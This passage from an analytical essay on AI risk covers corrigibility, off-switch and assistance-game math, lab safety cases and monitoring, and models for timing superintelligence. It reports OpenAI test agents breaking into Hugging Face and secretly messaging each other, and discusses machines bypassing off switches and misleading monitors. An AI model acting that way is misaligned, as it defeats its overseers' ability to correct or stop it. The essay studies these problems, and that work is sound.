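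A more serious objection is that sensible engineers would prevent this. Pinker argues that a system that wrecked everything for the sake of one goal would be stupid rather than superintelligent, and that nobody sensible would give it control of the planet without testing it. Carmakers build for speed, but they also fit brakes and a steering wheel. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument in an online exchange that Russell recounted to Pinker. LeCun said that one would have to be extremely stupid to give a powerful system the wrong objective and then deploy it worldwide. Russell asked whether he meant something like maximising clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped doing that years ago and, when asked why, said that it had been the wrong objective.

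Russell is the only source for this story, which supports both sides. It shows that very able engineers can give a system the wrong objective and deploy it to billions of people. But Facebook noticed the mistake and changed the objective, and the software couldn't prevent the change. LeCun's confidence is reasonable as long as people can still make such corrections.

Russell doubts that testing would find such mistakes in time. Intel tried billions of examples on its Pentium chip and still missed an arithmetic fault. A superhuman system would be far harder to test, because what matters is its effect on the whole world. Pinker argues that if the world is too complicated for engineers to foresee everything a system might do, it is also too complicated for the system to foresee how people will react, and the system would have to learn from experiments that take time. This is a good reason to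 doubt that any machine could outwit everyone at the first attempt, but it is less reassuring about machines that learn from failure. The agents in OpenAI's test did so for days before anyone at the company connected them with the attack.

### Who controls the access

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that more intelligence doesn't automatically bring more power, because what a system can do in the world depends on what institutions allow. A bank can require two human signatures for a large transfer no matter how capable its software is, and a hospital can refuse to let a machine prescribe drugs.

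Most of the disagreement is therefore about the third premise, that a system whose aims differed from ours could achieve them despite our opposition. The fourth is now hard to dispute, at least for present methods, since OpenAI identifies four patterns of misaligned behaviour in its own models. Pinker trusts engineers to test a system before giving it power, while Narayanan and Kapoor trust institutions to limit what it may do. Both positions assume that people will keep deciding how much access machines get.

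There are two reasons to doubt this. A system may take access that nobody gave it, as the agents did at Hugging Face, or people may give it access themselves. Russell points out that companies are already giving AI systems control of laboratories and factories, and that Elon Musk promises to build millions or billions of humanoid robots. He complains that governments respond to the companies' warnings about extinction by offering them tax breaks and data centres.

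He also borrows the computer scientist Danny Hillis's comparison of the fossil fuel industry to an AI system with a badly chosen objective. The industry pursues profit, ignores much of the damage, and has so far outwitted everyone who tried to stop it. Pinker's simpler explanation is that people like energy, fossil fuels are convenient, and nobody has had to pay for the harm. He is probably right about the cause, but that would mean institutions failed for decades to restrain something harmful even without a superhuman opponent, which gives us little reason to rely on them.

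Russell told Pinker in 2020 that he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because he expected early warnings. He thought that if people couldn't then find a way to make the technology safe, they would probably restrict it severely. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", and one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, adds that it might be the last one we get. OpenAI responded by pausing some training and tightening its controls. But in late May, one of its teams had already noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. When OpenAI's security staff dealt with a related incident in early July, the leaders in charge didn't know about the agents' message board, and the tests resumed.

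## Whether a more capable system can be built to accept correction

Better monitoring might have caught OpenAI's agents in May, but it wouldn't have given them a reason to accept correction. Russell believes a machine can have such a reason, and that building superhuman systems could be wise if developers designed them around it. Researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible system to an employee crafty enough to use legal technicalities or manipulation to defeat every attempt to fire them.

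### A machine that doesn't know what we want

Russell's design, which he discussed in *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, has three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. It learns about them from human behaviour, including choices, inaction and the things people have made, as well as orders and requests.

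The safety comes from the machine's uncertainty about its objective. An uncertain machine can treat a person's shout to stop as evidence that it has misunderstood, whereas a machine that is certain learns nothing useful from the shout, because it is already carrying out the best plan for its objective. Russell also sees no need for a separate rule of self-preservation like the one Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots, because a machine that exists to serve people will keep itself in working order when that helps them and has no other reason to.

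The mathematical version is the assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The machine starts with a probability for each thing the person might want and revises these probabilities as it watches the person. In Russell's example, an observer sees someone withdraw money from a cash machine and assumes they wanted cash. But if the person then repeats the withdrawal in front of a camera, they are probably acting in a film. A person who knows the machine is watching may also behave differently, for instance by demonstrating what they want.

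AI researchers had a good mathematical reason for ignoring uncertainty about what people want. If a machine can never learn more about what people want, it can average over the possibilities and pursue the average as though it were certain. Russell points out that this shortcut fails when the machine can get more evidence, such as a person reaching for its off switch.

### What waiting is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) works out what this implies for the simplest kind of correction, switching a robot off. The robot is considering an action whose value to a person is *U*. The person knows whether *U* is positive or negative, but the robot doesn't. The robot can act without giving the person a chance to stop it. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off.

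A rational person allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting therefore yields *U* in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is max(*U*, 0). A robot that doesn't wait has to make the same choice in every case, so the best it can expect is the larger of E[*U*], the average value of acting, and 0. Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* and never less than 0, its average can't be less than either of their averages:

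E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

If the robot thinks that *U* could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives.

Suppose the robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth +50 and a 40% chance of being worth −40. Acting is worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 40 = 14, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 50 = 30, because the person will stop the action if it would cause a loss. The robot therefore does better by 16 if it leaves the switch alone than if it acts, even though it has no rule requiring obedience.

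This depends on the person's judgement. Suppose they make the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 50 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 40 × *e*, or 30 − 46*e*, which is more than 14 only while *e* is below about 0.35. If the person decides by tossing a coin, *e* is 0.5 and waiting is worth just 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a switch that goes off at random to a lightning strike, which gives the robot no information about its plan. They also say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show a big red off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool. Their own model of human error assumes better judgement than a fixed *e* does, because in it people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

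### When the machine has made up its mind

The robot also has less reason to wait as it becomes more confident. In the table below, the action is still worth either +50 or −40, and only the robot's estimate of the chance of +50 changes.

| Estimated chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a person who never errs | Error rate above which waiting is worse than acting |
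|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14 | 30 | 35% |
| 90% | 41 | 45 | 8% |
| 99% | 49.1 | 49.5 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 0% |

If a robot is 99% sure that an action is good, a person who makes one mistake in a hundred decisions is already too unreliable to be worth consulting. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting for even a perfect judge, and it does worse by waiting for anyone who might wrongly stop it. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference, in which a machine stops deferring to people once it has learned enough about them. The machine may still be unsure about many other human values, but only doubt about this particular action gives it a reason to wait.

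A machine that is justifiably confident about what we want doesn't need correcting, but people need an off switch mainly for the cases where that confidence is unjustified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that even a machine with perfect knowledge of someone's preferences may lack a fact that the person has, and so choose something disastrous. Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine permanently unsure, because it would then be much less useful, and the loss grows with the number of things it could do. Their model also assumes that the switch is the machine's only source of information. A machine that could learn in other ways might disable the switch, investigate, and decide for itself.

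### A sign the wrong way round

The result also assumes that engineers have correctly described the range of possible human preferences. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if they haven't. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In its example, a risky action is worth 2 to the person half the time and −50 otherwise, while a safe alternative is always worth 1. There is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, in which case the machine assigns the −50 outcome a value of +54.

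A machine with this error may be quite unsure which case it is in, but it rates both above the safe alternative. Nothing it could learn from the person would change its choice, so it ignores an order to shut down. In 5% of games it does this and the outcome is terrible. The person loses 50 each time, which averages to 2.5 across all games, and the gains from the other games can't make up for that.

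Carey then supposes that the engineers hard-wire the machine to stop when told. The person can now ask for the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But this doesn't protect the person if the machine can reach its goal by a route on which the switch doesn't work. A large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because even a correctly programmed machine would then aim to be shut down and do no work. Engineers could instead give the machine a reward for shutting down exactly equal to what it expects to lose, but this fails as soon as the machine finds some trivial benefit in avoiding the switch, such as being able to reuse its parts.

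Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on as little as possible, ideally one small module that engineers have verified, rather than on an entire model of human values. This is persuasive because people will most need the switch when that model is wrong. It is also compatible with Russell's approach, because a machine could have good reasons to wait and still have a switch that works when its reasoning fails. Carey's examples show, however, that engineers would have to prevent the machine from bypassing the switch.

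### When the machine knows more than the person

In the original game the person knows everything relevant, but nobody can expect to know everything that a superhuman system knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave each side part of the information. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and her assistant knows whether the program it has obtained is legacy or modern code. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

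| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where the average value is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. That gives an average of 1 over the four cases. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and consults her only about modern code. The best plan for the person is therefore one in which the assistant sometimes acts without asking her.

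Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, it can make the decision alone, so a machine that has all of a person's information has no need to defer to her. Giving the person more information, or the machine less, can backfire, because sometimes the machine should then defer less often. Letting them exchange a limited amount of information can backfire in the same way. But if the machine can tell her everything it has observed, it can safely leave every decision to her.

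Nobody would mind an assistant that deleted files without asking if this worked out better on average. But the example shows that obedience in an assistance game is only a means to good results for the person. People need something more, such as Carey's hard-wired switch, if they want to stay in charge even when the machine would decide better, perhaps because they suspect it has misunderstood them.

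### From block houses to household chores

For years researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny worlds, with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein, Russell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to a version of Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. The assistant has to help a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

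With a standard learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks an untrained assistant places are wrong. The researchers' own method, AssistanceZero, predicts which house the person has in mind and what they will do next, then searches ahead for helpful moves, much as AlphaZero does in chess. The researchers trained it with a simulated builder based partly on recordings of five people.

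With the simulated builder, AssistanceZero placed about a quarter of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert, as chatbots are in an early stage of their training, built only about 3%. Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. When players broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, they were impressed that AssistanceZero removed others that were also wrong.

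This is good evidence that an assistant can learn from corrections even when the number of possible goals is enormous. It is much weaker evidence that people could keep control of one, because the experiment didn't test whether the assistant would let anyone switch it off. The researchers could also score each house against an exact plan, and nobody has a plan like that for what people want from life. Laidlaw and colleagues only sketched how to train language models this way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it.

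*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to language models without retraining them. Its program, REVOIR, has a model list several things the user might mean and weigh them against the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to a possible question, and asks the question only if the expected improvement outweighs the trouble of answering. This is the off-switch calculation with a penalty added for waiting. In planning household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the more they reasoned.

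But language models also played the users in that experiment. In Bean's medical trial, simulated patients did better than real people, so REVOIR may do worse with a tired parent who gives vague answers. The same kind of model also guesses what the user wants and scores each plan, so the method can't be more reliable than that model's judgement.

That judgement doesn't always improve with size. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) compared smaller and larger models from the same families. The larger ones picked the right task more often, but one of them was confidently wrong more often than its smaller relative, in 17.9% of cases against 4.8% on one set of tasks and 16.8% against 7.4% on another. A machine that is confident in a wrong answer has no reason to wait. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) found that many of the questions asked by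 models that interpret images were uninformative, and that the models' performance rarely improved when people answered.

It is also hard for a machine to infer what people want from what they do. Russell points out that a machine that assumes people never make mistakes will conclude that someone who loses at chess wanted to lose. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves, for a simple case with two possible goals, that a machine can't become certain of a person's goal by watching them take an action that suits both goals equally well. These difficulties arise even before one machine has to serve many people at once. In his 2024 talk to researchers, Russell said the field was "not ready" to tell people to throw away ChatGPT or Gemini and buy an assistance-game machine instead.

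### Designs that do less

Other designs avoid parts of the control problem by limiting what the system can do. In the same talk, *AI*, Russell described formal oracles, which only choose the next mathematically correct step in solving a problem or proving a theorem. Such a system can't lie, because everything it produces follows from information people have given it. Russell thinks it would be fairly easy to prove safe and could still be enormously valuable. He offers it as a third option if the world has to choose between shutting down AI and "driving off the cliff".

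A formal oracle gives up the ability to investigate the world and act in it. It could prove that a bridge will stand if the steel is as strong as the engineers say, but not that the steel is that strong. In mathematics this limit hardly matters. A computer can already check OpenAI's Lean proofs, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote them, although that system could attempt invalid steps, which an oracle's design would prevent. Russell suggests that oracles could also lead to safer cars and better medicine. They could help, but many of the hardest questions in medicine are about what happens in the body, and only experiments can answer those.

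Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, wants to build AI that has knowledge of the world but no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which he wrote with colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One produces theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both use probabilities to represent uncertainty. The system would treat what people write as evidence to explain rather than behaviour to copy, so it should be less likely to acquire their ambitions.

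Scientist AI would not run errands or carry out projects on its own. It could still help scientists, and it could estimate the chance that another AI agent's next action would cause harm and block the action if that chance was too high. Somebody would still have to define harm and decide how much risk is too much. A harder problem is that anyone who can ask it what an action will lead to can ask about thousands of actions and carry out the best one. A short program could do this automatically, which would turn Scientist AI into an agent. Its safety therefore depends both on how its developers build it and on who can connect it to which other systems.

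Narrow tools for science and medicine can't do as many kinds of work as a general system, but they are very unlikely to resist correction. The system that helped Swedish radiologists find more cancers examines breast scans, a task that gives it no reason to learn about hospitals or off switches. The task is also defined well enough that doctors could test the system in an ordinary clinical trial. Narrow tools can still be dangerous if someone misuses them. For example, software that designs medicines may also be able to design poisons.

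Russell expects general-purpose AI to be worth far more than any collection of narrow systems, because it could combine every kind of knowledge and skill in a single project. He is probably right, but someone who mainly wants cures for diseases gives up less by settling for narrow tools than someone who wants machines to do all the work. Companies will be tempted to connect many narrow tools to a language model that selects which to use, and that would bring back much of the generality and the risk.

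### How laboratories argue for safety now

The leading laboratories mostly build general agents, try to make them behave well through training, and add safeguards in case the training fails. They have begun to argue that this combination is good enough by using safety cases, a method taken from other industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

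In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing reinforcement learning on any of their most advanced models. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of ability adds its own complexity.

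OpenAI's guidelines cover training, containment and monitoring. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, explains that OpenAI wants to fix training exercises that reward cheating and to check whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. After a team writes its safety case, another employee looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the training run, and training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. These are sensible responses to the warnings OpenAI missed before the July break-in.

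Such a case rests mainly on people catching and containing bad behaviour. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet fully rely on its models' alignment to prevent harm during research. It therefore isolates the models and believes that developers should train the most advanced ones without live internet access. Its monitors also read the models' written reasoning, which works best if a model that intends to cheat writes down its intention. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

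Russell thinks this approach starts in the wrong place. He compares it to being given an alien spaceship and told to make it safe, and argues that systems should be "safe by construction". In his satirical history of aviation, the industry breeds ever larger birds instead of building aeroplanes, and when it can't show that the birds won't eat their passengers, it lobbies to abolish the rules. He wants developers to prove that a system won't cross certain red lines, such as copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers. Under his proposal, chips would run only software that comes with a proof they can check.

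He is right that companies chose a method that makes strong guarantees difficult, and that this is a poor reason to excuse them from giving any. But he goes too far when he says that developers who did their job properly wouldn't have to test their systems. A proof shows that a program meets a formal description, but people still have to find out whether the description fits the world. For example, whether a program is breaking into a computer depends on what the owner has permitted. Even the off-switch result depends on how often people make mistakes, which researchers can learn only by observing people.

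Layered safeguards are practical because companies can apply them to the systems they already have. But the layers may fail together, because a system clever enough to escape its isolation may also be clever enough to mislead its monitors.

### Evidence that a design is ready

To trust a design at superhuman level, people need reason to expect that it will still accept correction when it is more capable than those testing it. One successful test of today's system can't give them that reason. Testing a series of increasingly capable models would be more informative. Developers would have some reason to build a more capable model if confident errors and attempts to avoid being switched off became rarer as ability grew, and a reason to stop if either became more common, as confident errors did in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*.

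Testers should also plant faults. They could reverse a sign, as in Carey's example, or make a machine falsely confident, and then see whether it still stops when told. Stopping should leave the machine worse off by its own measure, and the machine should have a way to avoid stopping, such as handing its work to a copy of itself. Real people should supervise, because the value of waiting for their decisions depends on how often they are wrong.

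Showing through testing alone that a system reliably accepts correction takes a very large number of trials. If a system accepts correction in *n* independent trials without failing, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million trials without a failure. The acceptable rate depends on how much harm a failure would do. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which may be false if it can tell them apart. Evidence about why the system accepts correction, from a proof or from an understanding of its internal workings, could therefore be more informative than another million trials.

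A narrow medical tool can meet this standard through ordinary trials, and a formal oracle for mathematics probably could too. Assistance games have a clear theory and promising results in a block-building game and simulated households, but no one has shown that a highly capable machine built this way would let people switch it off.

Outsiders would also have to check the evidence, since the person who writes OpenAI's dissenting report works for OpenAI. The company seems to accept that developers need common standards. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, OpenAI has called for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Before passing each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't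 yet specify the first limit or how a developer would pass the check.

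## Weighing the gains against catastrophe and delay

Nobody has yet shown that a superhuman system would let people correct it, so building one would be a gamble, though it could still be reasonable if success is worth enough. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) responds to the warning that everyone will die if anyone builds it by pointing out that everyone will also die if nobody does, and that about 170,000 people already die every day. He imagines doctors regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys, killing every cell of a tumour without the misery of chemotherapy, and making old people's joints and arteries young again. A superhuman system that shared our aims could also help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons, so refusing to build one wouldn't make the world safe.

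This argument is strongest for people who are old, ill or poor. A healthy forty-year-old with a good salary can wait twenty years while engineers make AI safer, but most eighty-year-olds can't.

### A tenfold richer world

In *If We Succeed*, Russell makes the economic case for general-purpose AI by asking what it would be worth to give everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living. He leaves out more speculative gains such as endless life and faster-than-light travel. He takes "respectable" to mean the 88th percentile in the United States, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. World output would have to rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. The last tenfold rise in output per person took from 1820 to 2010 and required railways, electricity, computers and much else. Russell thinks general-purpose AI could produce the next one without revolutionary inventions, because it would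 make existing knowledge and skills available everywhere, with robots for the physical work.

The gain is $674 trillion a year. To turn a permanent yearly income into a single sum, economists divide it by a discount rate, which reflects how much less people value money that arrives later. Russell uses 5%, which gives about $13.5 quadrillion. If the change takes ten years, the figure falls to $9.4 quadrillion, and if it takes twenty, to $6.8 quadrillion. The better-known estimate of about $15 quadrillion comes from his 2024 talk, *AI*, where he called it the minimum cash value of AGI but didn't show the calculation. He may not have subtracted what the world already produces, since dividing the total annual output of $750 trillion by 5% gives exactly $15 quadrillion.

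A discount rate of 3% would raise the $13.5 quadrillion estimate to $22.5 quadrillion, and 7% would lower it to $9.6 quadrillion. The estimate also assumes that the gains reach everyone. Russell warns that companies, elites or countries may try to hoard the technology, and that land and perhaps raw materials would become relatively more expensive. World output of $76 trillion is already about $9,500 a person, well above international poverty lines, so extra output will end poverty only if poor people get a share of it.

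The $13.5 quadrillion figure helps explain why AI is hard to stop. Russell told researchers that even a trillion dollars for data centres looks small beside it. The figure is much less useful for deciding how much danger to accept. Economists commonly value an American life at about $10 million, which makes eight billion lives worth $80 quadrillion. By that measure, a gain of $13.5 quadrillion would justify a 17% chance of killing everyone. At $2 million a life, it would justify an 84% chance. These values are based on how much money people accept for small changes in their own risk, such as higher pay for a slightly more dangerous job. Nobody has reason to think they still apply when the whole species is at stake.

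### One in a million

Russell's standard is far stricter. In Sinha's *AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct*, an interview from early 2026, Russell said a moratorium on AI could be very short, and that anyone who developed safe AGI tomorrow should go ahead. But because failure could mean extinction, he asked what chance of it people would tolerate: "One in a million, one in a trillion?"

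He can't have reached that standard by adding up deaths among people now alive. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, and ordinary causes kill that many in about 70 minutes. If success would prevent most ordinary deaths, then once the risk had fallen to one in 100,000, waiting another day to lower it further would lead to more deaths among people now alive than it could prevent. The standard makes sense only if extinction is much worse than the sum of the individual deaths, because it also prevents everything that would have come afterwards, or if nobody has the right to impose even a small chance of it on others.

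### Years gained and years lost

The simplest way to compare the two sides is to count years of life. Suppose a person has 40 years left, and would have *L* years left if someone built a superhuman system and all went well. With probability *p* the system kills everyone at once. Building then gives the person (1 − *p*) × *L* years on average, which is more than 40 whenever

*p* < 1 − 40/*L*

| Years left if all goes well | Building is a gain while the chance of catastrophe is below |
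|---|---|
| 41 | 2.4% |
| 60 | 33% |
| 80 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 96% |
| 1,400 | 97% |

Two people who agree that the chance of catastrophe is 50% will therefore disagree about whether to build AI more capable than people if one expects modest medical progress and the other expects an end to ageing. On this rule, Russell's one-in-a-million risk would be worth taking for an extra 21 minutes of life.

Under this rule, the acceptable risk also depends on age. If success left everyone with 60 years to live, someone who now has ten years left would gain at any risk below 83%, while someone who has 55 years left should refuse any risk above 8%.

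Few people would follow the rule. The row for 80 years is equivalent to a coin toss in which heads doubles someone's remaining time and tails kills them immediately. Bostrom accepts that most people would turn this down, perhaps even with $10,000 added. They value the next ten years more than ten years a thousand years from now, whereas a simple average counts them equally.

### The price of waiting

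A developer can also build later, when the system may be safer, but about 0.7% of the world's population dies during each year of waiting. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% today, building now leaves 90% of present people alive on average. After a year's wait, 99.3% of them are still alive to face a new risk, *p*′, so waiting saves present lives only if 0.993 × (1 − *p*′) is more than 0.90, which means *p*′ must be below about 9.4%.

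| Risk of catastrophe today | Level it must fall below to justify waiting one year | Level it must fall below to justify waiting ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | No level is low enough |
| 10% | 9.4% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 49.6% | 46.4% |

The greater the danger, the easier it is to justify waiting. With a 10% risk, a fifteen-year delay can't save lives on balance among people alive today, even if it makes the system perfectly safe, because ordinary causes will have killed 10% of them by then. This assumes that success would prevent nearly every ordinary death. If it prevented only half of them, a year's delay would lead to about half as many avoidable deaths.

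The answer changes if future generations count. Suppose that 800 billion more people will live if humanity survives, a hundred times the present population. A year's delay means losing about 50 million present lives, but cutting the risk from 10% to 9.99% saves 80 million future lives on average. Almost any improvement in safety then justifies the wait, provided that waiting doesn't create another danger of extinction. Bostrom helped make this argument famous. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom recalls Bostrom's 2013 claim that reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives.

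Philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss when people who might have existed never do, and no measurement of AI systems can settle the disagreement. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is good or bad only because of how it affects particular people, usually those who already exist. An impersonal view also counts the lives that would otherwise have existed.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

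Bostrom's 2026 paper adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the other view for later work. He objects to comparing building superintelligence to Russian roulette, as Russell and others do. He compares it instead to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill her, but without it the disease will, and she has to decide whether to wait for a better surgeon.

In his basic model, people have 40 years to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The second figure is how long they would live on average if everyone kept the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. These figures produce the 97% in the table of lifespans, which would fall to one third if success added only 20 years.

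He then lets safety research reduce the risk each year. Write *m*₀ for the yearly chance of death without superintelligence, *m*₁ for the chance with it, and *r* for the rate at which the risk of catastrophe declines. His formula implies that the best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Bostrom sets the annual death rate, *m*₀, at 1/40, or 2.5%, because a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year gives people an average of 40 years left to live. But people's actual chance of dying stays low for decades and then climbs, so only about 0.7% of people now die in a typical year. His model therefore exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. The next table compares the delays in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with those the same formula gives for a death rate of 0.7%. Both sets of delays assume that safety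 research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| Risk of catastrophe today | Best delay at 2.5% deaths a year | Best delay at 0.7% deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 12 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 21 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 27 years |

With Bostrom's death rate, the best policy is to launch once the risk falls to about 19%, but with a death rate of 0.7%, it is best to wait until the risk is below 6%. The right-hand column somewhat overstates the longer delays, since today's people will die at a higher rate as they get older, but even a partial correction to Bostrom's rate lengthens the best delay from months to years.

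The best delay also depends on how fast safety research progresses. If research works very quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly works at all, waiting achieves little, so the longest delays come in between. Bostrom finds that a 50% risk that research can't reduce is a reason to launch at once if future years aren't discounted, but a reason never to launch if they are discounted by 3%. Assuming that life after a successful launch is twice as good shortens most delays, and assuming that people are averse to risk lengthens them again.

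His most useful refinement is to separate the time before a superhuman system exists from the time between building and releasing it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can then study the system itself and perhaps get its help. He therefore favours developing it quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full release ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). In a version with safety tests, the timing of release depends on the test results instead of a fixed date. The plan relies on people being able to study the system without losing control of it. It would be unwise to take that for granted after agents that OpenAI was only testing broke into Hugging Face.

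Bostrom doesn't claim that his models support any particular policy, and he lists many ways an attempt to pause could backfire. Research might move to secret military programmes. Chips and better algorithms might pile up during the pause and produce a more sudden advance when it ended. A temporary ban might become permanent because there would always be a reason to wait a little longer.

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected in the forum discussion that existing people also want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom replied that the paper considers care for relatives, and that people's concern for their parents is as much a reason to launch earlier as concern for their children is to launch later. He left the wish that humanity should continue for a separate analysis. This is a large omission, because a person can hold that only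 existing people matter and still think extinction would be a disaster for those people, since it would destroy what many of them care about most.

Another critic in the discussion argued that the same reasoning would have told every earlier generation to stake humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom answered that he was exploring one moral view among several, as philosophers often do, and that governments don't consistently give much weight to distant generations either. The first part of his reply is fair, but the paper's conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without qualification, and a hurried politician could easily take that as advice. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, fears this. He thinks ordinary people, if asked, would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

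### What wealth is worth

Most of Bostrom's gain comes from longer lives. The Stanford economist Charles Jones looked first at wealth alone. According to SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, he began with a rough calculation whose result surprised him. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, and brings a 1% chance of extinction for every year it runs. Society chooses how many years to run it. If people survive, they keep the higher standard of living forever. (He published the final version, *The AI Dilemma*, in 2024.)

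Running the AI for another year makes sense as long as

*v* ≤ *g*/*δ*

Here *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, and *v* is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, *g*/*δ* is 10, and continuing is worth the risk until people are so rich that *v* rises from 6 to 10.

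How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer, which economists represent by a number called *γ*. When *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption does a person as much good as the last, and at higher values each doubling does less good than the one before.

| *γ* | Years of running the AI | Consumption grows by a factor of | Total chance of extinction |
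|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* falls to 5. That is already less than 6, so society should never switch the AI on, whichever of the three values is right. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up", but in the first row, changing from one to the other reduces the recommended use of the AI from forty years to none.

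When *γ* is 2, there is also a limit to how much wealth can improve a person's life. On the scale that Jones's figures imply, being dead scores 0, an average American life scores 6, and a life with infinite consumption scores 7. An average American with these preferences would refuse a gamble on infinite consumption if the chance of death were more than one in seven, or about 14%. A tenfold rise in consumption, like the one Russell describes for the world as a whole, would justify a risk of death of at most 13% when *γ* is 2 and 28% when *γ* is 1.

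Jones finds that even cautious people may accept large risks if AI greatly reduces ordinary deaths, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do. He and Bostrom agree that medical gains do far more than financial gains to make a high risk look acceptable. Jones also expects poor people to accept more risk than rich people, because additional income is worth more to them.

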